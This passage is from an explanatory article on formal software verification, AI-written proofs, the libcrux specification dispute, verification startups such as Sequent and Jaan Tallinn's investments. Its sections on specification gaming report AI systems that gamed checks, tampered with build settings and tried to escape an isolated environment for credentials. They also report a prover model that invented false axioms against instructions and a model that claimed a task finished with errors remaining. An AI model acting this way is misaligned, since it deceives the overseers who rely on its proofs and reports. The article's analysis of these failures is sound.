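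The specification also needs a rule about when a withdrawal must succeed, such as "If *a* ≤ *b*, then a withdrawal of *a* succeeds." But even a sound contract can break this rule if the caller supplies too little gas or the payment goes to a contract that refuses it. The engineer has to list such exceptions, and a careless one can make the rule useless again. For example, if the rule lets withdrawals fail whenever an administrator has paused the contract, an administrator can lock up the money by never ending the pause.

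Contradictory assumptions can also make a theorem meaningless. Suppose an engineer assumes that the contract holds no ether, that at least one user has a positive balance, and that the contract always holds enough ether to cover all balances. No state satisfies all three, so any conclusion follows from them, including that nobody can ever lose money. HOL4 would accept the proof because it is valid. The contradiction is easy to see here, but a real theorem may have dozens of assumptions.

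People can easily lose track of which rule a proof is about. The home page of the Foundation for Verified Software shows an illustrative theorem about a correct Vyper compiler, followed by a corollary that no reachable state violates safety. The corollary doesn't follow from the theorem, because a correct compiler translates an unsafe contract into equally unsafe bytecode. Someone still has to define safety for each contract and prove that the contract meets that definition.

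### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, specialists argued in public about wrong specifications in libcrux, an open-source cryptographic library that Cryspen develops and has partly verified. The critic was Symbolic Software, Nadim Kobeissi's auditing firm.

In late 2025, libcrux produced wrong results on some kinds of computer without reporting an error. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) says that Cryspen fixed this bug quietly and that outsiders had to file the security advisory. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published five more vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. One was in a 32-bit counter that numbers encrypted messages. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returns to zero and the library reuses numbers that it must use only once. With one common encryption method, this lets an attacker forge messages.

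Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. As evidence, he cited the record of HACL*, an older library that he helped to build and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code and added 1,800 lines of unverified C, just over 1% of the total. Over nine years, they twice found errors in their specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

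The critics then looked for errors in the verified part of libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes three. All three concern ML-KEM, a US standard that lets two parties agree on a secret key and is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

The simplest is a rounding error. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 to *d* bits and later expands them. Expanding a compressed number *y* means calculating 3,329 × *y* / 2^*d* and rounding to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so programmers usually add half the divisor before dividing. With *d* = 4 and *y* = 1, the divisor is 16, and (3,329 + 8)/16 rounds down to 208. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 8 and gave 312. The author had apparently reused 1,664 from the compression formula, where it is correct because the divisor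 is 3,329.

Symbolic Software claims that the specification was wrong for every input at all five values of *d* that it lists. This is true for four of them, but when *d* is 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

The error in the encryption specification was more serious. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a form that it can multiply quickly, and it has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification left out one of these conversions, so it added polynomials in different forms and the sum was meaningless. The remaining error was in a lemma, a small theorem used in a larger proof. The lemma stated that a function for reading 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, returns only 0 or 1. A developer had copied it from the one-bit version without changing the limit.

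In both cases where the specification was wrong, the program itself was correct, so any attempt to prove that they matched should have failed. But the project's build settings made the checker accept the relevant modules without proof. Slow modules were exempt by default, and Symbolic Software found no script in the project that turned on full checking. The false lemma went undetected for the same reason, yet Cryspen's documentation listed the module containing it as fully verified.

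Bhargavan had written that Cryspen accepts a change to the code only after verifying all of the code again. Symbolic Software's evidence contradicts this for the modules in question, with file names and line numbers that anyone can look up. The critics have the better case on this point, because a program isn't verified if nobody has run the check. Bhargavan's claim about the verified code holds only in a narrow sense, since the errors were in the specifications and a proof and would not have given users of ML-KEM a wrong result.

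Symbolic Software has its own interests in the dispute, since it sells audits and in May published a competitor to one of the libraries it had criticised. The firm also complains that Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its fixes and then adopted them under the chief executive's name, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later counted thirteen flaws in the Cryspen libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. This fits Bhargavan's experience that most bugs occur where there is no proof. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

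### A wrong specification that the proof exposed

In remix7531's Bitcoin proof, the checker did run, and it caught the same kind of mistake. The code is about 300 lines of C that multiply two numbers and take the remainder after division by a fixed number *N*, a step in making every Bitcoin signature. The proof takes about 6,400 lines. A failed proof revealed that the specification of a helper function was missing "mod 2^256". If the build had accepted that function without proof, the wrong formula could have gone unnoticed, as Cryspen's did for about 18 months.

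A specification that was merely too weak would not have made the proof fail. If remix7531 had specified only that the result is smaller than *N*, the proof would have succeeded, but so would a proof for a program that always returns zero.

The finished proof covers the portable 64-bit version of the code but not the faster assembly version. Before verifying the code, remix7531 removed some internal checks and rewrote its macros (abbreviations that the compiler expands) as functions. The guarantee extends to the machine's instructions only if people compile the code with CompCert, the compiler that has its own proof of correctness.

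### Failures outside the model

In a model of Ethereum, a "user" is an address, and anyone who can sign for that address is the user. If a thief steals Alice's private key and withdraws all 10 of her ether, the contract still follows the rule that a withdrawal can't exceed the user's balance. No proof about the contract could prevent this, because a withdrawal signed with a stolen key is as valid as one Alice signs herself.

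Hardware can also fail. If a memory fault changed one digit of a bank balance, a proof about the bank's software would be no protection, because the proof assumes that memory keeps its contents. Smart contracts are unusually safe from this problem. Thousands of nodes run the same transactions, so if a faulty memory chip gave one node a different result, the network would ignore that result.

Models also commonly omit time. Suppose a program compares a guess at a four-digit code with the real code one digit at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer when the first digit is right, so an attacker who measures the time can find the digits one by one in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. If the model records only the program's answers, even a perfect proof wouldn't reveal this weakness. Bhargavan admits that compilers sometimes reintroduce timing differences that programmers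 have carefully removed, and that Cryspen does not prove the compiled code is free of them. Timing leaks matter less for smart contracts, because the data they store is public.

Proofs from large verification projects also depend on conditions that are easy to miss. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and the startup Theorem about 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. The proofs assume a simplified model of Linux and programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so the proofs don't apply directly to the libraries there.

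Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis, doubts that proofs can replace testing. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, he points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code. Lazarus (2026) reports in *Startup Antithesis turns years of real-world chaos into hours of simulated mayhem* that Antithesis sells a competing method, so Wilson has a commercial reason to stress this. But his account is plausible, because a test runs the real program with its real compiler and libraries, so it can reveal a problem that the proof's model leaves out.

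Clark Barrett, a co-founder of the verification startup &Truth, defends proofs in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*. He says testing tools find many problems, but their users never know whether one more is left. A proof settles that for the rule and the model it covers. Barrett, too, has a product to sell, and his point is compatible with Wilson's. Bhargavan, who has spent years on verified code, considers testing and manual review as essential for verified libraries as for others.

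### Faults in the trusted base

Cryspen verifies Rust code using hax, a tool that translates part of the Rust language into F*, a language for proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticises this approach. The proof is about the translation, so if hax mistranslates a line, the proof can be valid while the Rust program misbehaves. Bhargavan says Cryspen has to test and review hax, along with F*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries.

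The wrong results of late 2025 came from this unverified layer. Some processors have special instructions that speed up cryptography, and libcrux needs substitute code for machines without them. Bhargavan wrote a faulty substitute but tested on modern machines, which never used it. Kobeissi also lists a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in Signal, the messaging app. This error too was in unverified code, so the failures would have happened even with every verified module correct.

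Axioms are part of the trusted base too, because the checker accepts them without proof. One of Kobeissi's thirteen flaws was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. It made some proofs about code for Intel processors unsound, because those proofs depended on axioms. A false axiom is more dangerous than a false specification because it may lead the checker to accept proofs that it should reject, whereas a false specification will often make the proof fail.

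The proof checker itself could also be faulty. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, describes proof checkers as small, verified programs that are virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past. That description fits Candle but apparently not HOL4. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a less reassuring view. Most users of HOL4 have been researchers who wanted their proofs to be right, but an AI system that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its work has an incentive to get proofs accepted whether or not they are valid. For a contract that holds a lot of money, it would be worth running the finished proof through a second, independently written checker, because an invalid proof would then have to get past both.

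### Why AI makes the wrong rule more likely

Dina reports that at Google DeepMind, Kumar studied how AI systems find shortcuts that follow a rule literally but miss its purpose. DeepMind calls this specification gaming, and in 2020 Kumar and eight others co-wrote an article that made the term better known. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) retells one of DeepMind's examples. Researchers wanted an AI agent to stack one block on another and rewarded it based on the height of one part of the block. The agent turned the block over, which raised that part without stacking anything.

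An AI system could do the same with proofs. Suppose its developers reward it for every rule that it turns into a formula and proves. A customer's rule is that no user can withdraw more than their balance. The contract has two functions that pay out money, "withdraw" and "emergency_exit", and the second has a bug. If the AI system defines a withdrawal as a call to "withdraw", the theorem doesn't cover "emergency_exit", so it is true and easy to prove. The engineer sees a formula that looks exactly like the rule, because the omission is in a definition above it.

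The AI system can come to favor weak formulas without doing so deliberately. Suppose it drafts 100 formulas, 80 that match the customers' rules and 20 that are too weak. Weak formulas are usually easier to prove, so suppose it proves all 20 of them but only 40 of the others. Keeping only the proved formulas raises the weak share from a fifth to a third. If the developers then train the system on its successes, it will learn to write weaker formulas.

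Kumar also worked at DeepMind on tampering, in which an AI system interferes with whatever measures its success. In a verification project, this could mean changing the build settings so that the checker skips a difficult module. Cryspen's settings made the checker skip a module that the documentation still listed as verified, although no AI system had changed them. More capable systems may find such settings on their own. In August 2026, according to Exame, Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes to study this kind of behaviour. The model learned to exploit them, and in simulated security tests it tried to break out of an isolated environment and obtain credentials.

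AI has become better at proofs, but writing specifications has remained hard. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that once proofs were automatic, the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly. Nine months later, an engineer at the software company Tweag (2026) described using AI to help write a program and its proof together. This was much faster than writing both by hand, but no faster than writing only the program, and the first obstacle the engineer named was the specification. The program was a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true. The solver was simple to specify, but the code that reads its input was not. This is one person's experience with one program, but it suggests that the everyday parts of software may be the harder ones to specify.

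June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that having AI write the specification as well can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia's summary. Their concern is justified when nobody reads the specification. If one AI model misunderstands a rule, writes the wrong formula and proves it, the customer receives a valid theorem and has less reason to look for the mistake than before the proof.

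### Checking the specification

Dina writes that AI never gets the final word at Sequent. This protects a customer against a badly chosen rule only if a person approves the statement being proved, as well as receiving the proof.

This is much less work than reading the proof. A reader of the Bitcoin result can skip most of the 6,400 lines and focus on the theorem, the definitions it uses and its assumptions. Slides for a 2026 talk published by the Beneficial AI Foundation list some questions to ask, such as what the trusted base contains and which assumptions the model leaves implicit. In larger projects, people may be unable to read even the specifications in full. When Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify Signal's encryption code, the agents flagged 1% of the codebase for human review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's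 encryption protocol*. That saves a lot of time, but an agent that has misinterpreted a rule may fail to flag it.

Engineers can also prove several properties together, so that one covers what another leaves open. For the withdrawal contract, a reasonable set would be:

- **Limit:** if a withdrawal of *a* succeeds, then *a* ≤ *b*.
- **Record:** if it succeeds, the new balance is *b* − *a*.
- **Payment:** if it succeeds, the user receives *a*.
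- **Other users:** if it succeeds, nobody else's balance changes.
- **Access:** if *a* ≤ *b*, the withdrawal succeeds, unless the call runs out of gas, the user's account refuses the payment or another call holds the lock.

The contract that rejects every withdrawal satisfies the first four rules but fails the last, the access rule. To prove that rule, the engineer also has to show that the contract always holds enough ether to pay, which the other rules don't require.

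A good way to test such a set is to insert a bug on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds. Each of these bugs makes at least one of the rules false:

| Bug inserted into the contract | A rule that becomes false |
|---|---|
| It rejects every withdrawal | Access |
| It skips the check that *a* ≤ *b* | Limit |
| It forgets to reduce the balance | Record |
| It reduces the balance and sends nothing | Payment |
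| It also reduces a stranger's balance | Other users |

If HOL4 accepts a proof for one of the broken contracts, the specification does not cover that bug. Failing to find a proof is weaker evidence that it does, so the engineer should also look for a specific call that breaks the rule. The DeepMind team made a similar check with real bugs. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that old versions of Signal with known flaws failed verification.

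Running an example inside the model takes even less work. If a user with 10 ether withdraws 4 and the call succeeds, the contract doesn't reject every call. If the example also satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, those assumptions can't contradict each other. HOL4 can run such examples with Verifereum's model of Vyper.

Inserted bugs have the same weakness as tests, because someone has to think of them. An engineer who never considered "emergency_exit" when writing the rules might not think to put a bug there either. It therefore helps to have someone other than the specification's writer choose the bugs, starting from real attacks on similar contracts. For a Curve pool, one of the first bugs should be a lock that uses different slots for deposits and withdrawals.

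## How far has AI cut the cost of proof, and where does Sequent stand?

seL4, the core of an operating system, is the standard example of what a proof used to cost. Specialists took 20 person-years to verify it, which is the team's combined work, not twenty years of elapsed time as Tom's Hardware reports. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) counts 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At $180,000 a year per engineer, that work would cost $3.6 million, or about $400 per line of code. The total is well over Sequent's entire funding.

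In 2026, several teams used AI to finish proofs about widely used software in weeks or hours. They proved very different things, and some started from work people had already done.

### Proofs that programs don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, on the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. This kind of testing is called fuzzing. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the input to the library. Anthropic's model Claude turned 239 of these tests into specifications, which all have roughly this form:

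For every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, the program runs on *x* and exits normally.

A program exits normally if it has no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Claude also wrote the proofs, and Rocq, another long-established proof checker, verified them. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the new version. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

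Freedom from crashes is a valuable but weak property. An image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every file would satisfy it. The specification is very easy to write, though, because the same sentence works for all 239 entry points and nobody needs to know what a library is for.

### Signal's encryption

In November, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had verified Signal's encryption library, libsignal, as compiled for Linux on Arm processors. The agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million to show that the compiled instructions carry out the protocol correctly. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the project took four weeks.

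The proofs show much more than that the code won't crash. Signal keeps changing its encryption keys, so someone who steals a key shouldn't be able to read earlier messages. The thief should also be unable to read later messages once the phones have exchanged new keys, provided the thief no longer has access to the phone. The proofs cover this recovery, the privacy of messages and the identity of senders. When DeepMind put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved that each faulty version was insecure, rather than merely failing to verify it.

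The 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model being right, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. Those lines are only 0.4% of the total, but reviewing them at 100 lines an hour would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. DeepMind's researchers put most of their effort into specifications, and wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove."

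People and AI models wrote the security goals together, and human experts reviewed every goal. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, objects to letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, because the AI would be taking an exam it had written. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* takes his comment from an interview with Wired.

DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost. UA.News reports that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the project, so four weeks may underestimate the time needed for similar code that nobody has studied before. The proof also relies on assumptions about the low-level cryptography.

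### A proof for $467

Another team verified some of that low-level cryptography with an AI system called CryptoProver. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) describe a proof about curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses for elliptic curve calculations. The proof doesn't cover the Signal protocol. CryptoProver took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in AI model fees. The developers who first verified the library reported that it took three people five months.

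Sun and colleagues warn that these times are not directly comparable. The five months are calendar time, and nobody published the hours worked. The AI also had a head start. People had supplied:

- a contract for each public function, which specifies what the function requires and what it guarantees;
- a trusted library of definitions, axioms and arithmetic facts;
- a division of the work into parts, and the order in which to prove them.

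They had also tuned the system on this same library, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

After 52 hours and $1,452, the AI in an earlier version of CryptoProver reported that it had completed 97.1% of the checks. An audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had invented, and ten of the 11 axioms were false. One of the false axioms was that any string of bytes is the correct encoding of any point on the curve. The prompt prohibited new axioms, but no program enforced this. CryptoProver now automatically rejects new axioms, altered specifications and several other shortcuts. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

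In a second, even cheaper example, CryptoProver verified an implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, in 15 minutes for $4.14. The $4.14 doesn't include the time people had already spent translating the cipher's published standard into a formal specification and checking it.

The proofs of curve25519-dalek and libsignal don't combine into one proof of Signal's encryption. DeepMind used Lean on compiled code, while Sun and colleagues used Verus on Rust source code. Verus relies on a large automatic solver, whereas Lean and HOL4 check proofs with a small kernel.

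### How much time AI saves

A smart contract project gives a more cautious estimate of the savings. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, another smart contract language. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs with unsafe references to data. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That is four or five times as fast. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to come up with the new proof strategies. Of these projects, this is the most similar to a verified Vyper compiler, but Anthropic has since improved on the models Sergey used.

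Microsoft's experience suggests a larger saving. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Verifying one component of ML-KEM, the encryption standard in the libcrux dispute, originally took them about six months. An AI agent can now specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, and people then review it for a few days. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a speed-up because their other tools also improved.

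Blockchain developers have seen a similar change. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a network accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company now thinks AI might do more than 95% of the work. This is a guess, since nobody has repeated the work.

AI can also reduce the work of keeping a proof up to date. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Quentin Ochem (2026), product chief at the verification company AdaCore, describes returning to a proof he had completed seven years earlier for code that copies data in memory. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover no longer accepted the proof. Repairing it would have taken him several days, so he gave the job to an AI agent. Sequent's customers will have similar repairs to make whenever their code or tools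 change, and Egorov's promise to prove the same limit again depends on those repairs taking little effort.

### Why the length of a proof means little

A longer proof does not always establish a stronger property. Anthropic's proofs are 28 times as long as DeepMind's but establish a weaker one. News reports often give the length of a proof, as Smith (2026) does in the headline *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

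The same theorem can have a long proof or a short one. Someone could prove that two 8-bit numbers have the same sum in either order by checking all 65,536 pairs, with a line for each, or by citing a general law of arithmetic in one line. CryptoProver's proof of curve25519-dalek is about half as long as the human one, but length doesn't measure a proof's quality. Proofs about compiled code are especially long because each line of source becomes several machine instructions.

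It is more useful to compare what the theorems rule out:

| Project | Code proved | Property | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | Compiled | The program doesn't crash | Wrong answers |
| Sun and colleagues | Rust source | The library's functions give correct results | Leaks through timing |
| Ho and colleagues | Rust source | The code follows the cryptographic standard and doesn't crash | Leaks through timing |
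| Google DeepMind | Compiled | Messages stay private under the modelled attacks | Flaws in the low-level cryptography |
| Sequent | Not public | No user takes more than a set limit from one type of Curve pool | Losses up to the limit |

Sequent's property is closer to DeepMind's than to Anthropic's because it concerns what a hostile user can achieve over any series of actions. But a pool is much smaller than libsignal, and only DeepMind has published its specification and proof.

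### Sequent and its rivals

Sequent is competing with much better-funded companies. &Truth, Clark Barrett's startup, has raised $70 million, 32 times as much as Sequent. It is also connected to the $467 proof through Barrett and Sun, who are both at Stanford as well as &Truth. Metz names Axiom and Logical Intelligence among the other startups that hope to verify software with Lean.

| Company | Proof checker | Target software | Published work |
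|---|---|---|---|
| Sequent | HOL4 | Smart contracts | A limit on losses in one type of Curve pool (theorem not public) |
| &Truth | Lean | Software in general | Proof of curve25519-dalek, with Stanford and others (in Verus) |
| Theorem | Rocq | Open-source libraries | No-crash proofs for 239 entry points, with Anthropic |
| Axiom | Lean | Mathematics and software | Mainly mathematics |
| Harmonic | Lean | Mathematics and software | Mainly mathematics |
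| Logical Intelligence | Lean | Software, including Ethereum cryptography | More than 12,000 lines of proof for an Ethereum Foundation library |
| Runtime Verification | Lean, among others | Blockchain software | A method for translating Rust cryptography into Lean |
| Certora | Automatic solvers | Smart contracts | Methods for comparing versions of Curve's contracts |

The entries for Logical Intelligence and Runtime Verification come from the companies' own pages, *Aleph prover* and *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* respectively. Certora is probably Sequent's most direct competitor, since it already sells verification for smart contracts and has worked with Curve.

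Sequent's main advantage is that Cooper leads Vyper. If a language feature makes proofs difficult, he can propose changing it, while a rival has to work with the compiler as it is. Kumar has already helped verify one compiler, and the founders have models of Vyper and the EVM in HOL4. Competitors could use these open-source models too, but they would need people who know HOL4 well. Curve gives Sequent a real contract to work on and someone to ask what the contract should guarantee. That matters more as proofs take less work, because deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the job.

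HOL4 has far fewer users than Lean, and therefore fewer public examples for AI models to learn from. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, counts more than 240,000 installations and 8,000 public projects that depend on it. He says its mathematical library has over 2.2 million lines and that Lean has several independently written kernels. AI companies have also trained their models heavily on Lean. Claude's work in Rocq suggests that a strong general model can manage without Lean, although Rocq too has more public examples than HOL4. If models turn out to be much worse at HOL4, Sequent will need to train its own or spend more on each search.

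General-purpose models are probably a bigger threat to Sequent than any startup on the list. Anyone can rent them, and they are improving quickly. CryptoProver took 62.3 hours and $857 to verify curve25519-dalek with Claude Opus 4.8. With the newer Claude Fable 5, it took less than a fifth of the time and about half the money. Sequent would benefit from better models if Alan uses them, but its customers could also use them directly.

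Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that a small company can still build a system around a rented model that is worth paying for. When they gave Claude Fable 5 the same task without CryptoProver's tools and checks, the run cost $1,117, more than twice as much as CryptoProver's, and the model reported the job finished while seven errors remained. But CryptoProver's code is public, and future models may need less help.

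DeepMind did the Signal project for free and has not announced a commercial service. If it or Anthropic started selling proofs of smart contracts, Sequent could hardly compete on computing power. Its best chance is in Vyper contracts, where its knowledge of the compiler is hard to replace. That market is fairly small, although demand for proofs may grow. Kleppmann expects programmers to want AI-written code to come with a proof so they don't have to review it by hand.

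### Do AI attacks weaken secret code?

Cooper's ambitions beyond crypto are based on the view, reported by Dina, that secrecy protects old code less and less from AI-powered attacks and that cheap proofs favour defenders.

AI has made attacks cheaper when the attacker can read the code. Anthropic turned a known Linux flaw into a program that takes full control of the machine, for less than $2,000 and in under a day, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Models can also find bugs that depend on what a program is for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule without necessarily crashing. Given only the source code, the best of four methods found 11 of them using Claude Mythos 5, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found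 15. Some of the bugs may have been in the models' training data, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recalled.

These tests used open-source software, so they are only indirect evidence about secret code. Secrecy now gives little protection to software that customers install on their own machines, because attackers have the compiled version, and the Signal and OSS-Fuzz proofs show that AI can reason about compiled code in detail. A bank's central system runs on the bank's own computers, so outsiders can only send it requests and study the answers. AI would help attackers most after someone leaked or stole the code, when it could make sense of millions of undocumented lines that might have taken people months to read. Cooper's claim is therefore convincing for software that attackers can obtain, but less certain for systems they can't.

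Ethereum's programmers have never had this protection, because anyone can download a smart contract's bytecode. If Cooper is right, banks will no longer have it either.

### Do cheap proofs favour defenders?

Better bug-finding tools help both attackers and defenders, and an attacker may need only one bug. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and each side independently finds 80. The attackers will find about 16 of the 20 that the defenders miss. If better AI lets each side find 95, the attackers will still find about five that the defenders miss. Code proved to follow a rule has no bugs that break that rule, however good the attackers' tools are.

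Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* similarly argues that security may stop being a race to fix the next flaw. Galois has an interest in this conclusion because it sells formal methods, but the reasoning is sound for attacks that the proof's model covers.

Timing is a problem for Cooper's argument. Anthropic also expects AI to favour defenders eventually, as fuzzing did, but warns that attackers could benefit more at first. Attackers can use a bug without waiting for anyone to review it, whereas fixes have been slow to follow from Anthropic's own search for bugs. Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside experts had reviewed 1,900 of them, maintainers had received 1,596 reports, and only 97 fixes had gone into the software.

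Proofs could ease part of this backlog, because a maintainer has to investigate a bug report, while a program can check a proof of the repaired code. But someone still has to approve and install the repair, and banks tend to change their central systems slowly and carefully. Cheap proofs will most help the defenders who use them before an attack, and owners of old code may well be among the last to do so.

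### What old bank code would need

Most of the cheap proofs of 2026 began with a good specification. ChaCha20 and ML-KEM have published standards, Signal documents its protocol, and Curve has its pool formula. Anthropic and Theorem could work without such documents only because they proved the same simple property for every library.

Old bank software often has no reliable description of what it should do. Suppose an account holds $1,000 and earns 5% a year, paid monthly. One month's interest is $4.1667, but the program pays $4.16. Dropping the fraction of a cent might be a bug, a deliberate policy, or a bug that became policy after customers had received thousands of statements based on it. AI can work out exactly what the program does, but someone at the bank has to decide whether it is right.

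In the bug tests, when the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the rule that each bug broke, the best two methods found 20 and 21 of the 21 bugs, up from 11 and eight without it. This gain overstates the benefit of an ordinary specification, because a bank's engineers wouldn't know in advance which rule to point to.

The platform may be less of an obstacle than it used to be. DeepMind's agents themselves wrote much of the model of Arm instructions, memory and Linux processes. They could presumably do the same for a mainframe's documented instructions, but the databases and other systems around the program would be harder to model.

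A bank could still get some benefit without a full specification. From the least knowledge of the business required to the most, it could try to prove that:

1. The program never crashes or corrupts its memory. Anthropic's approach might work here, with a model of the bank's machines.
2. A new version gives the same answers as the old one. The old program then serves as the specification, so the proof would preserve its bugs as well.
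3. The program obeys a few simple rules, such as that a transfer between two accounts never changes their total.
4. Every calculation is correct. This requires a complete specification.

The second option would help banks that want to replace old software, because much of the risk is in changing something by accident.

Program size remains a problem. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor considers widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines the lower-risk candidates for verification, and even those would take considerable resources. A bank's system may have millions of lines and only one owner to pay for the work.

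Even if AI wrote all the proofs at no cost, people would still have to review the rules that the code is proved to follow. If a system has five million lines and AI drafts one rule for every hundred, experts would have 50,000 rules to approve. At ten minutes each, this would take more than 8,000 hours, or between four and five person-years. Verifying seL4, a far smaller program, took much more work than that, but the reviewers would have to know what the system is supposed to do, and many of the people who know may have retired.

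## Why would an investor worried about AI back proofs of code?

Neither Jaan Tallinn nor Metaplanet appears to have explained publicly why Metaplanet invested in Sequent. Tech.eu's reporter cites the growing use of AI to find software flaws as context for the deal, but not as a reason given by the investor.

Metaplanet's other investments don't show whether concern about AI risk led it to back Sequent, either. AIN (2024) counted more than 160 companies in the firm's portfolio, including SpaceX and Woola, an Estonian maker of protective wool packaging. According to AIN, the firm looks for innovations that could bring an "outsized return" and benefit humankind. A proof tool fits that description, but so do many investments unrelated to AI risk.

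Tallinn has, however, spent years explaining why he invests in AI companies although he thinks AI could end humanity.

### From Skype to Anthropic

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.6 billion. A few years later he came across essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Tallinn writes in *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity* that the arguments convinced him instantly. He invested in DeepMind in 2011 and joined its board. Before Google bought the lab in 2014, he took part in discussions that led to the promise of an ethics board as a condition of the sale. He says this ultimately failed.

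In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, which valued the company at $623 million according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). He invested again the following year. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* cites a Forbes estimate that he invested about $60 million in total, through Metaplanet. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, his stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had invested. These figures are approximate because his exact holding is not public. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites people familiar with the original investment who said he had not expected it to make money.

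Sequent's entire $2.2 million round, only part of which came from Metaplanet, equals 0.014% of the Anthropic stake. The deal is therefore weak evidence that Tallinn considers proofs of code important for AI risk. The money did not come from selling Anthropic shares on the stock market, because early shareholders cannot sell until several months after the listing.

### Does investing in AI companies make them safer?

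In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn said of his strategy, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." He believes someone less worried about safety might have invested in Anthropic if he hadn't. He also wanted to be a voice of concern inside the companies, and he gives some of his wealth to AI safety non-profits.

In that 2023 interview, he said "Plan A failed." The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published an open letter asking AI labs to pause new research for six months, and Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign it. (Anthropic said it never signs petitions.) Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading labs, but was not sure anyone should be building such systems.

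Critics object that funding a safety-minded lab still speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. Tallinn saw this danger too. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". ERR News, summarizing a Wall Street Journal profile from September 2026, reports that the AI safety community is divided over whether to work at and invest in AI companies or to support only independent research.

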